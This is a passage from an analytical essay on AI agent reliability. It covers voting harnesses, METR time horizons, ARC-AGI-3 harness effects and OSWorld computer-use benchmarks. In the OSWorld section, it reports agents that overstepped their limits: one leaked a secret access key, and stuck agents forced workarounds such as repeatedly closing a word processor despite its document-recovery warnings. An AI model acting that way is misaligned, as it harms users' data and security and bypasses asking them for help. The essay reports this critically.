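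The result strongly supports the unhobbling view for this puzzle. The model could already make each move, and a harness made it reliable over a million moves without changing its weights. There is little evidence that the method transfers to other tasks. Meyerson and colleagues describe promising preliminary results on multiplying long numbers, where the models also had to work out how to split the problem.

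### When the votes share a mistake

The calculation for three and five votes assumed that errors are independent. In an early check, GPT-4.1 mini attempted 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. If errors in the full run had been independent and equally likely on every move, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but this happened more often. Some positions were much harder for the model than others, for no apparent reason.

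Even a few shared errors can make the voting fail. Suppose the model still makes one error per 1,000 moves, but 1% of those errors come from positions where it gives the same wrong answer every time. A 20-disk puzzle would have about ten such positions, and no number of votes would fix them. If the model is wrong 60% of the time at some position, adding votes makes the majority wrong more often, 68% of the time with five votes and about 98% with 101.

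MAKER therefore discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. Long answers were often confused, and about 10% of those longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it removed many cases where two votes failed together. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, to make errors less alike. Different models may still make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar data.

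Voting is harder to use on tasks where correct answers can differ. In the Tower of Hanoi, each position has one right move once the strategy is fixed, so correct answers match exactly. An engineer designing a program may have a dozen acceptable next steps, so another model would have to judge which answers are equivalent, and it could be wrong too. Nobody knows in advance how many steps the engineer's job has, and a decision that looks sensible on the first day may turn out to be a mistake on the fifth, after much else depends on it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that the reach of their method depends on whether important problems can be split into small enough steps, and whether anyone can find the split at a reasonable cost.

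### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures performance on longer software tasks without requiring anyone to split them up. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight runs per model on each task. METR then fits a curve to the results:

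chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that the model is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, not that the model itself works for an hour.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour and o3 about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Tworek complains that models have no good way to learn from failure.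 That may be true of their weights, but they had evidently become better at recovering from mistakes within a task.

The 50% horizon overstates what the models can usefully do, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%. Both horizons were growing at about the same rate, however, with doubling times of 212 and 213 days. The 50% horizon is about four times as long, or two doublings, so models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 14 months after they reach 50%.

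Recent horizons are hard to measure because the tests contain few long tasks. In its January update, METR raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, a progress report from METR (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to one half, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR publishes current figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

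The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that human time tracks difficulty well overall, but with a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The tasks are also cleaner than most work, because a program can score them and they don't involve interacting with other agents.

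### A half-life for agents

It may seem odd that an agent can finish an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one, which might be only two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work and that any failure ruins the task. Then

chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

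and the 50% horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, fairly close to the measured 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, though it has one adjustable number instead of two. He had not yet run a formal statistical comparison.

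The model implies that the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person 52 seconds. With a doubling time of seven months, 99% success on a given task would arrive about four years after 50% success, and each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about two more years. People seemed to do better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps they were better at correcting earlier mistakes, though Ord noted that mixing people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

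In February 2026 he withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve:

chance of success = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On this curve, agents do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones than Ord first thought. With k = 0.6, the agent with a one-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 3 seconds. Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than Hamilton's. He cannot tell from the data which curve is right, so he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

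A falling curve does not even show that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of four hours on half of the tasks and 15 minutes on the rest. It will complete 45% of one-hour tasks on average. A single constant failure rate would imply 20% at two hours, but the average is 36%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier kind of task.

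Zhao tried to separate the two explanations by looking at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. No model in METR's data showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in the older data, the rate seemed to rise. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. All of these results rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with these data. A rising rate could also mean that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them.

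In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution alone by giving models a correct plan to follow. Models still failed as the number of steps grew, and they made more errors when their own earlier errors were in the context. Larger models had this problem too, but reasoning before each answer largely removed it. MAKER avoids it by giving each call only the latest position.

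The paper's title refers to another of its findings, that an improvement in accuracy that looks negligible on an ordinary test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If the error rate is constant, a model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9% it has the same chance of completing about 693, and at 99.99% about 6,900. Rapid growth in METR's horizons may therefore come from quite small gains on each step.

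### Whether more computing power is enough

Narayanan doubted that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. In a discussion with him, Cotra imagined an agent that could plan a wedding, but only by triple-checking everything at great expense. He did not expect such costs to remain a barrier for long.

Within months, Meyerson and colleagues had built a system for solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that was close to the agent Cotra described. They achieved reliability through extra calls to a cheap model, and they could estimate the cost beforehand. Narayanan could fairly reply that splitting the task and checking the steps were the innovation, and that a puzzle with one right move at each step is very different from planning a wedding.

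METR's data give a reason to doubt that extra attempts would help as much elsewhere. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Much of the failure evidently comes from particular tasks that a given model cannot do. Voting does not help on such tasks, because nearly every attempt is wrong.

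Even so, as new models' horizons have grown from one hour to many, the models have also succeeded more often on tasks of a fixed length. This is evidence against treating reliability as a fundamental barrier, at least up to 80% success on tasks that a program can score. It does not refute Narayanan's narrower claim, because developers changed the training methods and data as well as adding computing power.

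He also distinguished between tasks by the consequences of a mistake. A person can check an agent's research report before relying on it, but a shopping agent may already have spent the money by the time anyone checks. METR's agents can fail without consequences, while an agent that handles real purchases would need a success rate far above 80%. Ord found that equally plausible curves differ by a factor of 20 in that range.

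## Unfamiliar puzzles and the software around the model

METR's tasks come mostly from software work, which developers train models heavily to do. A good score on them does not show how well a model would handle unfamiliar tasks. François Chollet has argued since 2019 that a test of intelligence should measure this ability, and he designed the ARC-AGI tests to do so. The newest ARC-AGI test also provides unusually clear evidence that a model's harness affects its score. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in one harness and 99.9% in another.

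### Skill and the ability to learn

A developer can make a system good at almost any single task by giving it enough practice or building in enough knowledge. Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs his tests, builds on that definition.

A fair comparison of people and machines under this definition has to limit how much practice and prior knowledge help. The ARC-AGI tasks therefore differ from one another and require only basic ideas, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

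| Test | Released | Task | Typical time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Work out a rule from a few pairs of grids | 30 seconds |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with several rules to combine | 5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn and win a game without instructions | 8 minutes |

On the first test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Then o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third test, reports that base models without reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. The gap was therefore real for models that answer at once, and training them to reason closed most of it.

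### A grid puzzle and a game

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle with shapes that a person might see as spaceships. In the input grid, coloured cells lie inside each ship, near its exhaust. In the output grid, those cells have moved from the interior to extend the ship's nose in the direction of travel. The test-taker sees three such pairs of grids and a fourth input, and has two attempts to produce the fourth output exactly. It has to notice for itself that the shapes have an inside and a front. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 all failed this puzzle.

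An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys, selects a cell or undoes the last move. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do, how the guards behave and what counts as winning. In its prompt, the model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what it learned in the earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize keeps the rest private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

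The score depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (actions a person needed / actions the model needed)²

If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game, and it compares the model with the median player among those who finished the level.

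The claim that people score 100% means only that at least two of the ten testers finished every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Johan Land's system on ARC-AGI-2

When ARC-AGI-2 came out, o3 scored about 3% on it. By 3 February 2026, ARC Prize had verified much higher scores. Land lists these among others.

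| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel (at least two people solved each puzzle) | 100% | $17.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Land, an independent researcher, built a system that combines GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5. It makes 29 attempts at a hard puzzle. In 8 of them a model gets the grids as text, in 10 it gets them as an image, and in 11 it writes a program that turns the input into the output. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each picks two answers. The system submits the two answers with the most support.

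It beat GPT-5.2 by 20 points but cost about 20 times as much, including money spent on failed calls to the models. Spending more on a single model helped much less. GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and did barely better.

Land could inspect every attempt on the public puzzles, which have 167 test grids. At least one attempt was right on 144 grids, and the system submitted a correct answer for 128. Submitting the most common answers would have solved about 120, so most of the gain seems to have come from making many varied attempts. The judges added a little by sometimes picking a correct answer that most attempts had missed. On one puzzle, for example, 20 attempts gave one of two wrong answers, and the judges picked the only correct attempt.

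The models could therefore solve many puzzles that they usually got wrong, which fits the unhobbling view. But Land also put some of his own knowledge into the harness. He warns the judges in the prompt that the test grid often introduces a new mechanic, and he tried nine ways of writing the grids before choosing one. He tuned the system on the public puzzles, though its score was only about three points lower on the hidden ones. It also scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which he had not used in designing it.

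As Land had expected, its lead did not last long. By mid-2026 GPT-5.6 scored over 90% by itself at a negligible cost per puzzle, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an issue of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Search with hand-written ideas can solve some of the puzzles without a language model. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) that their program solved 13% of the public puzzles for far less than a cent each.

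### From 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3

When ARC Prize launched the third test on 25 March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score as 0.37%, measured against the second-best of the ten human players. Measured against the median player, the best score at launch was 0.50%. The results below are later ones, from hidden games in ARC Prize's own minimal harness.

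| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that earlier models could win a level but failed to use the win to reinforce the actions that had produced it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra worked out the rules of a game and wrote them down in its own shorthand. One of its plans read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers after the verbs stand for the colours of moving parts.

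Squaring the ratio could make a moderate gain in efficiency look large, since a model that needs 20% more actions than a person scores only 69%. But ARC Prize reports that the best models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. So most of the rise probably comes from newer models understanding more of the games.

Astra's run of 55 games cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

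### What the second harness changed

ARC Prize's minimal harness, called the Standard harness, carries the model's visible reply over to the next turn but discards its private reasoning. In July, OpenAI examined how the harness worked with GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model had to work out the game again on every move, from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

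The Provider Adapter harness instead keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next and shortens a long conversation by compaction, which means summarising the earlier part. Neither feature contains knowledge of the games. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, and other developers can switch them on too.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

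| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The familiar scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best from each column. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. The second harness cost less at every effort level, so extra computation does not explain the gap. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the second.

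ARC Prize did not test the two features separately, so these runs don't show how much each contributed. The bottom row suggests that keeping private reasoning is not the whole explanation, since a model set to no reasoning should have little of it to keep. The no-reasoning setting also beat low effort in the Standard harness. Perhaps Astra put more of its reasoning into the visible reply when it could not reason privately, and the harness preserved it.

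OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same two features raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest such an effect.

This is one of the clearest cases of unhobbling in the field, because the weights stayed the same, the harness included no hints, and the gain held across 55 hidden games. The Standard harness had arguably hobbled the model, since OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. The second harness is also closer to the situation of human testers, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize still considers the Standard harness a fair test of whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, and believes a future AGI should pass under those conditions.

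The harness let Astra use its in-context learning. ARC Prize has described carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning, but Astra's weights do not change.

A harness made for particular games gives much less reliable results. ARC Prize had outside researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on games the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let Opus 4.6 search its own history with Python code. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% without a harness by Nvidia and cleared every level with it. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how much knowledge of the games Nvidia had built into the harness.

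On programming tasks, METR and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found much smaller differences between good harnesses. This may be because a programming agent that loses its earlier reasoning can recover much of what it learned by reopening the files and rerunning the tests. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model's reasoning may be the only record of its evidence for a rule.

### Practice on similar games

The harness cannot explain the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, because both scores come from ARC Prize's minimal setup. Astra may be better at learning in general, or OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games.

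The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could do this for the older grid puzzles. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that produced correct ones. Repeating this millions of times would leave few unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with the first two tests, by accident or on purpose. In its published example, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although the prompt never gave the colour code. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, which is widely available online, but not that Google had trained it on millions of puzzles.

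Practising for ARC-AGI-3 is harder because the hidden games have little in common with the 25 public ones. A developer could still invent its own practice games, and ARC Prize's analysis leaves open whether OpenAI did so for Astra.

TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, despite scoring eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3. This gives some reason to doubt that Astra is a much better general learner, since such a model might have improved on the index too. But such tests mostly reward knowledge and practised skill, so better learning could easily leave scores on them unchanged.

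Even if practice explains most of the rise, the ability would still be real. A model has gained something useful if, after practising on thousands of invented games, it can learn a new one in fewer moves than a person. It would have learned this ability through practice instead of already having it, and the value of the ability would depend on how well it transfers beyond games of this kind.

### What the score says about general intelligence

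OpenAI's launch post treats 99.9% as the ceiling of the test, and according to TNW the company declared the AGI era based on that score. The post also quotes ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra is "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling Astra AGI is lacking.

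ARC Prize is cautious because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It also admits that, before the launch, it wrongly expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even where both could win.

Some critics thought the test had targeted the wrong thing from the start. Before the scores jumped, the forum user momom2 compared the ban on harnesses to forbidding step-by-step reasoning on ARC-AGI-1. momom2 also predicted that the games would become trivial once developers trained models to set up their own harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper itself had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would move into developers' own products, as step-by-step reasoning had.

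Chollet has since accepted part of this criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July 2026 he said harnesses containing knowledge of the test were off limits. He considered general settings that any customer can use fair if the results state the settings and the cost. Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate score under that rule.

The result does not refute his broader doubt about current methods. The paper, which lists him as the designer of the test, argues that reasoning models work well only where the base model knows the subject and a program can check the answers exactly, and that human reasoning is not limited in this way. A program can easily check whether a game has been won, so Astra's score does not contradict this claim. The score also does not measure the computation between moves or what the model learned in training, and both matter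 if intelligence is defined by efficiency.

ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation, which Case and Danger give as the subject of ARC-AGI-4. The foundation says its tests measure whatever gap remains between people and AI, so it has to make a new one each time models close the last. Each test can expose a real weakness, but the one discussed here lasted less than six months, and even a long series of tests cannot show that any one weakness is fundamental. Patel's list of bottlenecks has the same problem.

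## Using a computer

An office computer has dozens of programs, and a single job may need several of them, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 game gives a model only one small grid and a few keys. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that computer use was perhaps the most straightforward of his three remedies. He expected models trained on images as well as text to manage it "in one fell swoop", and imagined them joining video calls, answering email and using a firm's own software. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that computer use was still one of the things "actually blocking deployment", because it was not yet reliable enough.

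### How a model operates a screen

The harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context window. The model outputs an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type. The harness carries out the action, waits a few seconds and takes another screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a step limit.

The model therefore sees only a series of still pictures. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, describe a task on a hotel booking site where an advertisement drifts across the page. The model finds the ad's close button, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

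Misplaced clicks are a small part of the problem, however. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 published runs that five tests had marked as failures, and judged 122 of them to be genuine failures. Only 14% of these came from carrying out a reasonable plan badly, for instance by clicking in the wrong place. Bad plans caused 35%, and another 39% came from stopping too early, not checking the result or not noticing that an action had done nothing. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing that there were none.

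Longer jobs also require the model to keep track of many facts. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent has to file an expense claim by reading the firm's rules, matching receipts in an email account to bank charges, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email can change the claim while the agent is working, and the agent has to ask the user about one inconsistency. Agents could do most of these things separately but still submit a claim with wrong entries or missing documents. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own mistakes.

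### Short tasks and whole jobs

XLANG Lab released the original OSWorld in April 2024 and a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). Its tasks typically take a person about two minutes. A program checks only the final state of the machine, so the model can reach it by any route. Epoch AI notes that about 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model is supposed to identify them.

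Amodei recalled that the score was perhaps 15% when Anthropic first released computer use in late 2024, and put it at 65–70% by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 83.5%, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) gives 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 in August. Epoch AI warns that comparisons over time are uncertain because XLANG Lab keeps revising the benchmark's instructions, but these revisions can hardly explain most of so large a rise.

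OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent at release, Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning, completed 20.6% of them, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

The fall from 83.5% to 20.6% is much smaller than it would be if errors simply compounded. A 1.6-hour job is about as long as 48 two-minute tasks, and an agent with an independent 83.5% chance of success at each would complete all 48 less than once in 5,000 attempts. Since agents do far better than that, they must either recover from many of their mistakes or make them mostly on particular kinds of task.

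How long a task takes a person was also a poorer guide to its difficulty for agents than in METR's software tasks. Only 11% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than half an hour were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. Many of these required quick reactions or checking something by eye.

### What the 72.6% measures

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, and each task has about 27 checkpoints. Partial credit is the average share of the available points the agent earns. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on partial credit, so on the tasks it did not complete, it earned about 43% of the points on average.

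OpenAI announced a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Steel.dev, a company that tracks published results, lists this as a partial-credit score on the offline subset of tasks in a revised release from August 2026. Astra could have fully completed anywhere from zero to 72.6% of those tasks, and Steel.dev doesn't give the completion rate. Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, publishes full-completion scores for newer models on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard.

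| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | All 108 tasks, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Listed by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, first entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Listed by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Listed by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own run, with modified tasks and grading |
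| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI's own run, offline subset of the August release |

Snorkel AI's November 2026 table offers the closest comparison with the June record. Its main entries have the same 500-step limit and let the model send several actions at once. The table gives two different results for Opus 5 at every level of reasoning effort and doesn't explain why. The reason may be that the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading, as Steel.dev notes. Even the lower result is about 50% higher than Opus 4.8's, but Opus 5 finishes fewer than half of the jobs even in the higher one.

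Astra's score is best compared with other partial scores on the offline subset. Steel.dev lists 70.2% for Opus 5, 69.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra's lead in accuracy is small. But OpenAI estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

An agent can finish a task and still be unsafe to use. In one run, an agent uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key stored in one of the files. Agents that got stuck often used forceful workarounds instead of asking for help. One repeatedly shut down a word processor and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Such behaviour would hold back deployment even if completion rates were much higher.

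### A thousand identical attempts

Progress on long software tasks has been much faster. In June 2026, the best agent on OSWorld 2.0 finished a fifth of the jobs, which typically take 1.6 hours. By then, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon on software tasks at 16 hours or more. The models and the kinds of test were different, but the gap is still very large.

Patel found this puzzling, because it is easy to check whether an order went through or a tax return was submitted. His explanation, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning the developer can run it thousands of times, in parallel, from exactly the same starting point.

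To make a model better at programming, a developer might take a program with a missing feature and pack it into a container, a sealed software environment in which every file and setting is fixed. The developer then makes a thousand identical containers, and the model tries to add the feature once in each. Automatic tests show which attempts worked. Because every attempt started from the same state, the developer can attribute differences in the results to what the model wrote and use training to reinforce the successful attempts. The developer then deletes the containers and starts again with fresh copies.

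Now suppose the task is to buy a kettle on Amazon. Patel expects Amazon to detect a thousand agents at the same checkout and block them. Even if it let them through, every successful order would charge a card and remove a kettle from stock, and nobody outside Amazon could reset the shop, so later attempts would start from a different state. The price or page layout might also change between attempts. If an attempt failed because the kettles had sold out, the training program would discourage correct clicks.

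Live websites cause trouble even in tests, which need far fewer attempts than training does. Eight Google Drive tasks in the original OSWorld may fail before the agent starts because of network changes, and XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* lets researchers leave them out. Dong and colleagues examined 23 failed runs from AssistantBench, a test on the live web, and found that five failed because of problems such as search engines that no longer worked or pages that required visitors to prove they were human.

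Developers can get around this by building copies of websites. The *OSWorld 2.0* team built 31, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, partly to avoid blocks and changing layouts. Patel says such copying is still slow and labour-intensive, and the team's experience supports him. Trained staff designed about 90% of the final tasks and also prepared the files and scoring programs. Two people then worked through each task from start to finish. When the team had a language model propose tasks, it produced unrealistic files and strung together unrelated steps.

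Checking the results is also harder than Patel suggests. Dong and colleagues found that 15% of the failures they examined were not the agent's fault. In most of these cases the agent had done the job, but the checking program did not accept its solution. A checking program can also accept a wrong solution. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the program checks only the places along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route. In training, errors like these would teach the model the wrong thing.

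### Other explanations

Patel mentions two other possible causes. Models see far less good visual material than text in pretraining, and video fills the context window much faster than text. He estimates that an hour of video takes about a million tokens.

A shortage of visual material would help explain why agents do badly at jobs that depend on exact shapes and layouts, such as rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing, but not why they forget a rule they have read or fail to check a form before submitting it. Limited context explains some of the forgetting. It also makes the drifting advertisement harder to handle, because a model could follow the button by watching the screen continuously, but would fill a million-token window in about an hour. These causes are compatible with Patel's explanation, and the published results do not show how much each contributes.

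Simple changes can close part of the gap. Letting Opus 4.7 send several actions at once, instead of waiting for a new screenshot after each, raised its completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%. Models can also use their programming skill to avoid the screen. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and direct connections to programs. This was efficient but sometimes caused errors, as when it edited a spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row.

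Most of the improvement probably required more than such changes. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from practice on copied software, but companies pay for environments that teach models to use particular programs, and Aschenbrenner's multimodal models did not learn to use a computer well in one step. A gap that developers narrow through such training is learnable rather than fundamental, but the models did not already have the full ability.

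Patel thinks the gap may soon close. He expects computer use to make "a ton of progress" once models can program well enough to build very accurate copies of applications, which would give models something to practice on. Building the copies would also be good practice for programming, which developers have found easier to train than computer use.

Amodei, by contrast, expects practice in a broad range of environments to help a model handle tasks it has not trained on. He told Patel that Anthropic does not use the environments to teach every skill separately, and compared them to the varied internet text that gave GPT-2 the same ability. On this view, a model that has practised with enough programs will be able to use one it has never seen. Testing this would require knowing which programs the model had practised with and giving it one that was not among them.

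### Skills that nobody can replay

Patel worries more about work that developers cannot copy at all. His examples include building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. An election campaign happens once, over many months, and voters and opponents react to what the candidate does. The developer learns who won, but cannot rerun the campaign with one speech changed to find out whether that speech mattered.

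Developers can reproduce parts of such work. A model can practise writing legal arguments, or trade against a record of past prices, though those prices will not react to its trades. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. This works for factual questions, such as one about a missing bank statement. A simulated jury would be much harder to trust, because it would be only as accurate as the model's understanding of jurors, and understanding jurors is part of what the trainee lawyer needs to learn.

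AI companies are betting that training on tasks they can replay will carry over to tasks they cannot. Amodei said that Anthropic already sees substantial carry-over from tasks with checkable results to others, though he had a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. Patel is more doubtful, citing Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. This suggests to Patel that training may not carry over even from short tasks to long ones, though he admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

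People cannot replay elections either, but Lyndon Johnson, Patel's example, mastered politics in a career with only a few campaigns of his own. A model that needs thousands of attempts at the same problem cannot learn politics that way. It would have to transfer the skill from other kinds of practice, or learn far more from each real campaign than current training allows.

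## Learning on the job

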